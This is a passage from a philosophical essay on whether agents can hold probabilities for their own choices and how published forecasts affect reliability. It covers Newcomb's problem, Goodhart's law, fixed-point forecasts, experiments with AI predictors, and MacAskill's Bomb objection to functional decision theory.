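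He therefore considers a version in which she thinks only that she would *probably* do A if she bought the bet. Before anyone offers her the bet, she thinks A is unlikely. The offer makes her think she will probably accept it and do A. But a betting rate is a disposition to accept bets if someone offers them, so it can't depend on whether someone has made an offer.

This version seems to prove too much, because a bet placed today could also give her a motive next month, so she couldn't have probabilities for her future acts either. But Levi thinks people can predict their own future choices just as they predict other people's. A defender could imagine that the agent forgets each bet as soon as she places it, so that it can't influence her later. Forgetting wouldn't remove the bet's influence on a present choice, because she decides about the bet and the act at the same time.

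In his own argument, Levi treats the bet and the act as a single decision. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. She would rather buy a bet on A and do A than do B without a bet, even if the bet costs as much as it pays. Levi concludes that her betting rate must be one for A and zero for B. By the weak thesis, B is then not an option. Rules of rational choice could never rule out any of her options, because every option would already be rational. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her options.

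Rabinowicz replies with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. She is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not necessarily to accelerate without changing lanes. Similarly, an agent may be willing to buy a worthless bet on A and do A, but unwilling to buy the bet on its own. Her betting rate depends on whether she would buy it on its own.

Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no ordinary betting rates for her present options, and he concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an everyday example of a bet that changes the probability it is supposed to measure. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it.

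Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would avoid this problem. The agent agrees to a price C and a prize S without any idea whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Buying is worth P(A)S − C to her, and selling is worth C − P(A)S. If she judges the agreement by the worse of the two, she accepts it only when both are zero, so P(A) = C/S. The agreement gives her no motive to do or avoid A, because she doesn't know which side of the bet she will be on. Such ignorance would be very rare in practice, but the example shows that probabilities for acts can be connected with betting.

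### Forecasts that the agent would make out of date

The brain researcher Donald MacKay made a different argument, which applies directly to published forecasts. His *Man as a Mechanism* (1960) imagines a scientist who knows everything about the state of a man's brain and can calculate what he will do. She shows him a written description of his brain. If it concerns his breathing, she can allow for the effect of his reading it. But she can't do this for the part of his brain that takes in the description, because that part can't already be in the state that reading the description will produce, and if he believed the description, he would make it out of date.

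MacKay concludes that the scientist's description is valid for her as long as she keeps it to herself, but that the man would be wrong to believe it. He would be right to believe that he has a decision to make and that nobody will make it unless he does. MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, contrasts this with astronomy, where anyone who accepts the theory and the data is logically committed to accepting the predicted date of an eclipse. MacKay thinks a person making a free choice is not logically committed to accepting a forecast of it.

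When MacKay presented the earlier paper, a listener named Major Hume asked about a physiologist who misleads a contrary man. The physiologist calculates that the man will choose prunes if he hears that he will choose porridge, so he tells the man "porridge" and privately writes down "prunes". MacKay answered that the physiologist couldn't claim that the man ought to believe the forecast he was given. And if the physiologist revealed the private forecast, it would no longer be reliable.

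MacKay's argument is more convincing for a complete description of a brain than for a forecast of an act. Reading "will take one box" on the card changes the agent's brain, but she may take one box anyway. The Predictor may be able to allow for the card's effect, just as the scientist allows for a change in breathing. Whether any forecast would still be right after she read it depends on how she would respond to each possible card.

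MacKay also assumes that if something is true, anyone would be right to believe it. Moore's paradox, which Hájek discusses for a different purpose, is a counterexample. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" can be true of someone, though that person couldn't sensibly believe it. Similarly, a forecast could be true of the agent even if she would be wrong to believe it. MacKay may have found a limit on what she can believe, but that doesn't show that her choice is still undetermined.

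### Hájek's case for self-prediction

Hájek thinks a deliberating agent often has better evidence about what she will do than anyone else has. She remembers her past choices, and she may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Huw Price had argued that an agent has no evidence about her choice from her own point of view, and that her authority over her acts overrides any prediction. Hájek replies that if she has special authority on a question, she has more reason to have an opinion about it.

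According to Hájek, the strong thesis also makes opinions disappear for no good reason. Before dinner, you might think you are 50% likely to order red wine, but the thesis implies that you lose this opinion when you start to think about what to order, even though you haven't learned anything. Yet while you are choosing, you can surely judge that you are more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. Or suppose you are deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. On the strong thesis, you can't assign a probability to her worrying until you have chosen.

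Hájek's objection about experts applies most directly to a Predictor. If you know what probability a trusted expert gives to an event, you should normally adopt it. An agent might trust a Predictor in this way and learn that its forecast gives her an 86% chance of taking one box. On the strong thesis, she would have to ignore this figure merely because she is deliberating.

He also disputes Levi's claim that probabilities for acts would make the rules of choice redundant. A rational agent doesn't have to be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet know which option is rational, and she deliberates to find out.

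Vavova (2016) argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* that Hájek refutes some bad arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the view. She describes the view as the claim that a deliberating agent can't rationally accommodate evidence about what she is likely to do. An agent might have a probability for her act and still be wrong to use it when she decides.

### Deciding what to do and predicting what you will do

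Hájek calls the strong thesis "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", or DARC. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a limited form of it. They first argue that gaps in a person's probabilities are normal. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% sure that the butler is the murderer until she finds new evidence at lunch. While she thinks it over that afternoon, it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, but she has no new figure yet. Liu and Price think that deciding what to do is a similar kind of updating.

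This shows that such gaps are harmless, but not that deliberation must create one. The argument that it must relies on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of *transparency*. If you ask yourself whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not about your own psychology. Similarly, if you ask yourself what you will do now, you normally think about what you have reason to do. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you want toast, and then whether you expect to order toast today. While you are still deciding, the second question just repeats the first.

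Liu and Price accept that your phone might predict your breakfast orders, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent because it isn't responsible for the decision. They also accept that an agent can keep a record of what she thought before deliberating. Whether these cases refute the strong thesis depends on what we mean by "agent" and "credence".

James Joyce treats a partly formed intention as a belief about what one will do, so he rejects the strong thesis that deliberation leaves no room for self-prediction. But he agrees with Levi that it is fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) traces much of the disagreement to different uses of words such as "intention" and "prediction".

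Liu and Price seem right that the agent can't make her decision by looking up the answer on a card. But she can use the probability of her act without committing Joyce's fallacy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller who thinks she will probably go to Aleppo has evidence that Death is waiting there. That probability bears on where she would be safe, though it isn't itself a reason to go or to stay away.

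### Certain, but still up to you

Hieronymi (*Prediction and Decision*, draft of April 2026) also distinguishes asking whether you *will* do something from asking whether *to* do it. Evidence helps answer the first question, and reasons for acting help answer the second. But Hieronymi rejects the idea that the two questions belong to separate points of view and that an agent must therefore put her prediction aside to decide.

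Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk, but you have not yet decided to. If they want you to walk intentionally, they still have to get you to decide to walk, and you will decide because of the reasons you see for walking, not because of their forecast.

Hieronymi's main example is more ordinary. You are thinking about adopting a child, and your best friend is sure you will. You trust her judgment, so you are sure too. But you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to, and you haven't decided. As you slowly come to see them that way, you don't need to forget her prediction. If anything, you become more confident that she knows you well. The example relies on your friend's testimony because if you had predicted your choice from the reasons themselves, an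 opponent could say you had already decided.

Your adoption of the child is certain in this example, but it depends on your decision. If you instead have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of causing a fatal illness whatever you do, it is uncertain whether you will get ill, but this doesn't depend on your decisions, so it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to get ill. Hieronymi concludes that deliberation requires that an outcome depend on your decision, but not that it be uncertain. If this is right, the weak thesis is false as well as the strong one.

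A defender of the weak thesis could doubt that anyone still struggling with such a big decision is completely certain how it will end. But the example would count against the strong thesis even if you were only 95% sure, and you can't reasonably be more than highly confident in a fallible Predictor's forecast anyway.

In other cases, what you expect to do conflicts with what you think you should do. Professor Procrastinate thinks he should write a review but knows he won't finish it. He can sensibly plan around this, perhaps by declining the invitation. The philosopher Stephen White's character Pierre makes worse use of a similar prediction. He expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now to impress people. Hieronymi objects that Pierre acts on reasons he himself thinks are too weak to justify betraying the secret, not that he predicts his own weakness.

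An agent who sees a full box and the forecast "one box", but thinks she should take both, also faces a conflict. Unlike Procrastinate, she doesn't see the predicted act as a weakness she must plan around. If she expects to act on her conclusion, that conclusion is evidence that the Predictor is wrong.

### What this means for the other theories

EDT uses the probability of the forecast S given each act A, not the probability of the act. The usual definition of conditional probability, P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A), seems to require P(A) as well. But Rabinowicz and Hájek point out that an evidential theorist can treat conditional probabilities as basic. She would have to modify Jeffrey's original theory, which assigns probabilities to acts as it does to other propositions. An agent could then follow EDT and take one box without any opinion about which act she will choose.

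She would also lose one route to two-boxing, because the deliberation that Eells and Huttegger describe requires her to have probabilities for her acts.

A follower of CDT doesn't need probabilities for her own choices in Newcomb's problem, because she prefers two-boxing whatever she expects to do. In Death in Damascus, however, she can't calculate the expected utility of either journey without them. Skyrms's and Arntzenius's deliberational versions of CDT depend on these probabilities even more directly, since deliberating in them consists of revising the probabilities.

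Rabinowicz counts this as a reason to reject the strong thesis. Spohn replied that decision theory is not a theory of the process of deliberation. Even so, the traveller needs a way to compare the two cities. The weak thesis causes her much less trouble, because in the symmetrical version of the problem she ends up 50% sure of going to each city.

A follower of FDT needs to know how the forecast would differ if her procedure gave a different output, not how likely each output is, so the strong thesis doesn't affect her basic calculation. The weak thesis creates a difficulty if she already knows that she will take one box. On Hieronymi's distinction, she can still deliberate, because what she does still depends on her decision. But Hieronymi also says that you can settle whether twice two is four without seriously imagining that it isn't, and that practical decisions can be like this. A follower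 of FDT can't settle her choice this way, because she has to work out what she would get if her procedure produced two-boxing, even when she is certain that it won't.

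## Whether a forecast stays reliable once the agent uses it

Hájek thinks an agent may treat a forecast of her own act as evidence while she deliberates. Even if he is right, she still has to judge how good that evidence is. In the small model of disposition, forecast and act, the Predictor's 86% track record comes from people who never saw their cards, so it may not apply to an agent who has read hers.

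### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now refers to several different failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them. The paper considers a regulator who can't measure her real goal and bases her decisions on a metric instead. It doesn't discuss forecasts of one's own act, so applying its categories to them is an extrapolation, and some fit better than others.

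In the *regressional* form, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who picks the cases with the highest scores also picks cases where the error happened to be large. An agent could do this with forecasts. Suppose the Predictor will examine people up to 20 times, and they may stop as soon as they get a card that reads "one box". The Predictor misreads a disposition 5% of the time, and its errors are independent across examinations. Nearly everyone with a one-boxing disposition will get such a card, but so will 64% of those with a two-boxing disposition (1 − 0.95²⁰). A card from a single examination raises the probability of a one-boxing disposition from 0.5 to 0.95, while a card obtained in this way raises it only to 0.61. The probability that its owner will take one box is then 0.59 instead of 0.86, so the card is still evidence of one-boxing, but weaker. Manheim and Garrabrant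 think this effect is unavoidable with an inexact metric.

The *extremal* form occurs when someone relies on a metric outside the conditions in which it worked. An instrument may read too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for, and similarly an agent may be unlike the people in the track record. Neal's Predictor would have this problem if it used many traits. With 20 yes-or-no traits there are more than a million categories, and the Predictor would have to watch hundreds of millions of people to learn how often people in each category take one box. Neal suggests a statistical model that uses traits only singly and in pairs, which needs just 231 numbers. Such a model could work well for most people and badly for someone with a rare combination of traits. As a safeguard, Neal would use the model to sort people into a few broad groups, and then measure how a fresh sample from each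 group chooses. This keeps the accuracy right on average, but an unusual person can still be an exception within her group. Once the Predictor starts showing people their cards, everybody is in conditions that the old track record doesn't cover.

In the *causal* form of Goodhart's law, someone changes the metric directly without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores without teaching the students anything. In the small model, the box is full for 86% of the people who freely take one box. If an outsider picked people at random and made them take one box, it would be full for only 50% of them, because the outsider's interference doesn't depend on their dispositions. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether an agent's own choice counts as interference of this kind, so Goodhart's law can't settle their dispute.

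The Predictor can also cause this kind of failure by publishing its forecast. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The model was correct until the regulator acted on it. Similarly, a card adds an influence on the agent's choice that was absent when the Predictor studied people like her.

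The *adversarial* form involves a second party with different goals. Here the Predictor is in the regulator's position, wanting to reward one-boxers and looking for signs that someone is one. An agent who learned that it relies on library records could borrow the books that one-boxers borrow and then take both boxes to get more money. Others might defy a forecast because they dislike being predictable.

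A minority of contrary people can make a published forecast much less reliable. If 80% of agents ignore the forecast, which is 99% accurate for them, and the other 20% always do the opposite of what they read, the forecast is right for 0.8 × 0.99 of the population, or about 79%. An agent who doesn't know which group she belongs to should therefore be about 79% confident in it. If she knows that she ignores forecasts, she can still be 99% confident in it, and if she knows that she is contrary, she can be sure it is wrong. The Predictor can't fix this by studying the contrary group more closely, because any forecast it publishes for them will be false.

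But people can also respond in ways that make the forecast more accurate. If the 20% instead did whatever they read, it would be right 99.2% of the time. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows that even the standard worry about metrics is justified only under further conditions. In one example, we care equally about happiness and beauty but can measure only happiness. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of the other. Maximising happiness alone brings the total to about 4.25. With the same metric and limits, that is a loss if we started with 3 units of each and a gain if we started with 2 of each. Similarly, we can't say whether publishing a forecast will make it unreliable until we know how people respond.

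### When a published forecast can be right

A Predictor that knows how people respond to its forecasts can take that response into account. Suppose it publishes a probability q that the agent will take one box, and people like her who see this forecast take one box with probability f(q). The forecast is correct only if f(q) = q, which makes q a *fixed point* of f.

There is always a fixed point if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the published figure never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. Because f(q) is a probability, it is at least q when q = 0 and at most q when q = 1, so the two must be equal at some q from 0 to 1. Herbert Simon used this type of argument in 1954 to show that a published election forecast can be right even if voters react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did the same for economic forecasts in the same year.

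Take people who are moderately contrary, with f(q) = 0.9 − 0.6q. If they read that they are certain to take both boxes, 90% of them take one. If they read that they are certain to take one, only 30% do. A Predictor that began with a figure of 0.9 and kept publishing the result of the previous round would get these results:

| Published probability of one-boxing | Share who then take one box |
|---|---|
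| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.36 | 0.684 |
| 0.684 | 0.490 |
| 0.490 | 0.606 |
| 0.5625 (the fixed point) | 0.5625 |

The figures alternate above and below 0.5625 as they approach it. That forecast is correct when published because the Predictor has allowed for people's reactions, but it is not much use to the agent. Everyone who responds as she does reads the same number, so it can't distinguish those who will take one box from those who will take both. If she treats it as a forecast of "one box", it will be right 56% of the time.

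The forecasts don't always converge. With f(q) = 1 − q there is a fixed point at 0.5, but a Predictor that started at 0.9 would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Machine learning researchers study this circularity under the name *performative prediction*, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data after people have reacted to it. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that people don't react too strongly.

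Fixed points also make precise Neal's question about what happens when people learn only the Predictor's accuracy. An announced accuracy is correct only if the Predictor can achieve it among people who have heard it. Neal imagined the accuracy sliding from 0.7 down to chance, which would mean that 0.5 is the only figure that stays correct once announced. He expects more people to take both boxes when they hear a lower figure, but sees little reason to think they would become harder to predict.

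Some people may have more than one fixed point. For example, an agent who always does what she reads makes every forecast true, so the Predictor can get a perfect record with her by publishing any forecast. Its success would then be no evidence that it understands her. If it published "one box" and she took one box, the forecast would be a cause of her choice, and she would have no reason to conclude from it that she was already disposed to take one box before she read it.

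### The contrary agent

A completely contrary agent has no fixed point if she never acts at random. Suppose she takes both boxes whenever the published probability of one-boxing is at least one half, and takes one box otherwise. Her actual probability of one-boxing is 1 when the published figure is below one half and 0 when it isn't, so the two are never equal.

Philosophers call this case the *paradox of predictability*. It seems to show that even in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, no Predictor could forecast what such an agent will do. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, state it in a few lines. At a set time, the Predictor must print a forecast P, either 0 or 1, of the agent's act A. It succeeds if P = A. The agent sees the forecast and does the opposite, so A = not-P. Success would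 therefore require P = not-P, which has no solution.

They reject several explanations of the paradox. It doesn't depend on free will, because someone could program a computer to output 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. It doesn't depend on ignorance either, because it arises even if the Predictor knows everything about the agent. Suppose the Predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. It then knows that she will choose 1, but it can't correct the forecast to 1, because that would make her choose 0.

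Speed doesn't help the Predictor either if it has to give its forecast while the agent still has time to react. If it could wait until she no longer had time, it might print the right answer, but Rummens and Cuypers think this hardly counts as predicting her choice.

Their own explanation is that a printed forecast is a physical event, so it is part of the chain of causes it describes. The state of the universe already determines what the Predictor will print and what the agent will do, but nothing guarantees that the two will match. An observer outside the universe, whose forecasts had no effects inside it, could always be right.

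Hiding a forecast from the agent helps keep it reliable. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box keeps the agent from seeing what the Predictor forecast, so she can't reliably do the opposite. She could if both boxes were transparent, because their contents would reveal the forecast.

Michael Scriven drew a stronger conclusion in 1965. In his version nobody shows the agent a forecast, but she has the same information and abilities as the Predictor, so she works out what it will forecast and does something else. Scriven inferred that the information can't imply a correct forecast, and so human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers answer that in a deterministic universe her act does follow logically from the information. They say Scriven confused whether it follows with whether a Predictor that is part of her world can derive and state that conclusion without making it false.

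This criticism of Scriven seems right, but Rummens and Cuypers also say that a revealed forecast can come true only in exceptional cases, and their equations don't support that. Of the four policies open to an agent with transparent boxes, only the contrary one rules out a true forecast. With more acts to choose from, most possible policies still allow at least one true forecast. This count doesn't show how common each policy is, but the contrary agent looks like the exception here.

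Someone who does the opposite of what is forecast may not be unusual. In Death in Damascus, a traveller who saw which city Death's appointment book listed for her would go to the other one, because she wants to live. Death can't show travellers the book and still be right about where they will go, however well it understands how they think.

### How people respond in experiments

Psychologists have found that people choose differently once they know something they were unsure about, even when it shouldn't matter. Shafir and Tversky studied this in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Some participants defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. A companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, suggests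 an explanation. People may have one reason for a choice if an event happens and a different reason for the same choice if it doesn't. While they are unsure whether it has happened, neither reason is clearly available, and they may choose something else.

If people treat Newcomb's problem in the same way, a predictor's track record with opaque boxes will be a poor guide to what they do when they can see inside. Shafir and Tversky gave only the opaque version to the 40 participants who believed that a program had forecast their choices. The first box held 20 points. Participants were told that 92% of those who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, one-boxing was worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5, so the 65% who took one box chose as EDT recommends. But Neal notes that the points were worth only about a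 dollar and that the participants probably didn't think for long. Some may have cared about something other than the money.

In another experiment, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) had people try to beat a Predictor in what they call a "duel" with a computer that monitored their brain activity. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* describes how participants tried to earn points by pressing a button, while the computer showed a stop signal when it detected the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity that precedes spontaneous movements. Neuroscience News' *Do We Have Free Will?* reports that participants could still cancel the movement after the build-up had begun, but only if the signal came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started.

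The computer could correctly detect that someone was preparing to move, and she could still prove its forecast wrong by not moving. The duel is also a real example of the deadline in the paradox of predictability. A forecast that arrives in the last 200 milliseconds before she moves comes too late for her to prove it wrong, but also too late for her to use. Pressing a button takes much less thought than choosing between boxes, where people have plenty of time to change their minds.

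In the largest of these experiments, Naito and Shirado (2026, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*) gave versions of Newcomb's problem to 1,305 people online. In the main game, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. Participants were not told the prediction or how accurate the system was. No system actually made any predictions. In the first study, the experimenters filled Box B for everyone in the AI group. Other participants played the same game with a random device in place of the AI.

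| Study | Who or what decided | Share who took one box |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | AI | 41.0% |
| First | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| Second (601 people) | AI, no conversation | 45.0% |
| Second | AI, after a conversation | 42.0% |
| Second | Random generator, with or without a demonstration | 15.3% |

In the second study's conversation, a chatbot asked participants eight rounds of personal questions. It was instructed to make them feel that it understood them and knew what they would do next. The conversation made no significant difference. In a third study, 303 people read stories with the same structure, such as one about a firm that makes a job offer only if it has predicted that the candidate won't interview elsewhere. They made the choice that corresponds to one-boxing in 10.6% of cases without a Predictor, 26.7% with an AI Predictor and 36.6% with a human expert as the Predictor.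 People therefore defer to human predictors as well as to AI.

Naito and Shirado calculate that the AI reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, compared with what participants would have earned if all of them had taken both boxes. About 43% of those who faced an AI in the first two studies took one box, and each of them gave up a dollar. The reduction is 10.7% if Box B was always full, because they could have earned $4, and 42.9% if it was always empty, because they could have earned only that dollar. Both calculations assume that a participant's choice was not evidence of what was in the box. That was true in this experiment, because nobody had predicted anything, but the participants didn't know it.

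Evidential reasoning and trust in the AI can't fully explain why these participants took one box. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants in the second study estimated how often the AI would match their choice if they played 100 times. The average answer was about 62%. With these prizes, EDT recommends one box only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. Those who took one box also gave similar estimates to those who took both, though some individuals may have put the accuracy well above the average.

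Naito and Shirado think the rest of it is "internal coherence", a tendency to do what one expects oneself to do. Of the several statistical models they fitted to the choices, one that mixes causal and evidential reasoning fitted best, though only slightly better than a purely evidential one. Naito and Shirado couldn't measure each person's coherence, because each person had made only one choice, so they inferred it from the choices it was supposed to explain.

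Some participants' comments suggest other motives. One thought the AI would predict that she'd take the guaranteed dollar, so she did the opposite and took only Box B. But if the AI had predicted that, Box B was empty and she would get nothing. In Newcomb's problem, doing the opposite of what was predicted earns more money only if the Predictor predicted that you would take one box.

In a fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and were told after each round what the AI had predicted. Participants didn't know that it always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. One-boxing stayed about level in the first group and fell to 30.6% by the last round in the second. As a result, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI never changed its predictions.

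Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it is a clear case of a useless forecast whose track record improved after people saw it. But the second group had also found Box B empty in every round. Someone who has seen it empty four times has an obvious reason to take the other box as well, whatever she thinks of the AI. A better test would show people the prediction but fill the box at random, so that they could react only to the prediction.

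These experiments show that people's choices change when they believe someone has predicted them. A Predictor whose track record comes from people who didn't know about the Predictor should therefore expect different results from people who do. None of the experiments shows which choice is rational, and Naito and Shirado don't call the one-boxers irrational.

### How much reliability each theory needs

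A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem however accurate the Predictor is. In Death in Damascus, though, she needs to know how reliable the appointment book is, unless she can read it.

Under EDT, the agent needs to know how accurate the Predictor is for people in her position, who know that a forecast exists and how accurate it is supposed to be. With a hidden forecast and the usual prizes, she would take both boxes only if people's reactions to knowing this reduced that accuracy almost to chance. With Naito and Shirado's prizes, a fall from 70% to 65% would be enough. If the forecast is published, she takes both boxes whatever it is, so any published forecast that someone like her will take one box is false.

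A follower of FDT still takes only one box when she sees the million inside, so revealing the forecast doesn't make it less reliable, provided that the Predictor modelled her as someone who would see the box's contents. If the Predictor only studied how she chooses when the box is opaque, it has no basis for forecasting what she will do when she can look inside.

Levi holds that an agent who is still deciding can't adopt a published probability as her own, even if it is correct. The fixed point doesn't require her to, because an observer can find it by watching how people act after they read each figure, whatever they believe about it. The experiments don't test Levi's view, since Naito and Shirado asked people to estimate the AI's accuracy only after they had chosen.

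## Which situation the predictor forecast

A Predictor that has studied only how someone chooses with an opaque box can't tell what she will do when she can see inside. Every forecast of a choice is a forecast of what the agent will do given what she observes first. She might see nothing relevant, a full box, an empty box, or a note stating the forecast, and her decision procedure can produce a different act in each case.

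### Four policies and three questions

When both boxes are transparent, the agent sees either the million or an empty box. She can take one box or both in each case, so she has four policies. What each policy earns depends on the question the Predictor asked before deciding whether to put in the million. The last three columns of the table show her winnings, assuming the Predictor always answers correctly if it can and puts in the million if and only if its answer is "one box".

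| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Asks what she would do on seeing the million | Asks what she would do on seeing an empty box | Asks what she will actually do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 | $1,001,000 | No correct forecast |

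Under the usual conditional rule, the Predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million. The two policies that take one box in that situation earn $1,000,000. The contrary agent in the last row does worst, because she finds an empty box and takes only that. If the Predictor instead forecasts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the contrary agent does best. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) who sees the million should then take both boxes, although she should take one under the usual rule. The boxes look the same in both cases, so she has to know which situation the Predictor forecast.

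If the Predictor has to forecast what the agent in the third row will actually do, either forecast can be right. Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, considers how a Predictor that simulates people might deal with this. It could simulate her with a full box and with an empty one, which would distinguish all four policies, but it would still need a rule for the last two. One suggestion is to leave both boxes empty for people with those policies, so they don't even get the $1,000. Or the Predictor could start with one simulation and run the other only if her choice in the first didn't match the contents of the box. The agent in the third row would then get $1,000,000 if the Predictor simulated the full box first and $1,000 if it simulated the empty box first.

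Conditional forecasts are also harder to check than plain ones. Someone who finds the box empty may say she would have left the $1,000 behind if she had seen a million, but nobody can test this. We can check the forecast only for people who see a full box. Suppose the Predictor fills the box only for the one person in a hundred it is surest of, and they all take one box. Every forecast we can check is then correct, but the Predictor may have been wrong about many of the others.

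The forum post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes a similar difficulty with Parfit's driver, who rescues people from the desert only if they will pay him in the city. If the driver never makes mistakes, it is contradictory to ask what someone who never pays would do in the city, because he would not have taken her there. If he wrongly rescues even one such person in 10,000, the question makes sense. Another solution is to say that the driver forecasts her response to an input, in this case the sight of the city, since we can ask what a procedure would output for an input it will never receive.

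### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to forecast which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it forecast that she would take Right, and otherwise put no bomb there. It made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion forecasts. It left a note explaining that it forecast Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

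Under CDT and EDT, she pays $100 and lives. Under FDT, as MacAskill applies it, she takes Left. If her procedure outputs Left in this situation, the Predictor's simulation of her would almost certainly have output Left too, so she would have faced no bomb and paid nothing.

Before she reads the note, this policy looks like a bargain. Let L be the value of her life in dollars. Then

Expected cost of a policy of taking Right = 100

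Expected cost of a policy of taking Left = L / 10²⁴

The policy of taking Left has a lower expected cost than taking Right unless her life is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars. If it is worth $10 million, taking Left costs her 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average. People accept much larger risks to save $100. Once she has read the note, however, she knows that taking Left will kill her and that she can avoid this by paying $100 to take Right.

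MacAskill thinks FDT violates a basic principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what outcome each act would have, she should choose the act with the best outcome. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility, because each act has only one possible outcome. MacAskill thinks a version of the principle for near-certainty would serve just as well, if someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain of such things.

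FDT's advice depends on the Predictor being extremely reliable. If a life is worth $10 million, even FDT recommends Right when the Predictor errs more than once in 100,000 forecasts. In any realistic version of the case, the agent would doubt the Predictor more than that, so all three theories would recommend Right. One commenter on MacAskill's essay proposes replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, because people recoil from even a tiny chance of burning to death. That makes FDT's advice less shocking, but an agent who follows it still pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

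### Judging acts or procedures

Other commenters point out that paying Parfit's driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because the agent is already safe in the city. Anyone who thinks she should pay must reject the principle or find a reason for paying, such as her promise, that doesn't apply in the bomb case.

Abram Demski defends FDT by arguing that we should judge a policy by its expected value before the agent observes anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, taking Left is the best policy in Bomb, and the agent who finds the bomb is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. Another commenter compares MacAskill's objection to calling airline passengers foolish because their plane crashed.

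Unlike the gambler and the passengers, who can't do anything about their bad luck, the agent can still take Right. She is more like a passenger with a parachute who refuses to jump because boarding the plane was a sensible decision. A defender could answer that willingness to use a parachute doesn't make planes crash, whereas willingness to take Right leads the Predictor to plant a bomb. That difference is real, but it only explains why she should want to be someone who takes Left, which the critics already accept.

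MacAskill also objects to using earlier probabilities at all. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argues that judging the choice by your old beliefs would make avocado the better option, which is absurd. Demski replies that you should use your old beliefs to judge a rule for responding to each discovery. Even by those beliefs, the rule "choose hummus if you find that you prefer it" does better than "choose avocado whatever you find".

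When you choose a sandwich, picking the best rule in advance gives the same result as updating your beliefs and then choosing. The two methods can give different results when a Predictor is involved, because what you would do after one observation affects what happens in cases where you never make that observation. In Bomb, what you would do on reading the note affects whether there is a bomb.

MacAskill suspects that FDT answers a different question from CDT and EDT. He compares this to chess, where checkmate is the standard of success, but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a theory can tell us which acts are right without being a good procedure to follow. He interprets Yudkowsky and Soares as asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her life, and he thinks the answer depends on what the world is like.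 For example, in a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, an agent would do better to follow a different procedure.

MacAskill's alternative is to judge everything, including acts, characters and rules, by its own effects. In Bomb, it would then be best to be someone who takes Left, but still wrong to take Left. Demski doubts that we should separate these judgments. He thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. He adds that followers of CDT and EDT would often choose FDT if they could choose a procedure for later problems, while a follower of FDT would keep FDT. MacAskill can accept this, since a theory of right action need not recommend that people follow it. It is still uncomfortable to hold a theory on which you should become someone who will reject its advice.

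### What the simulated agent saw

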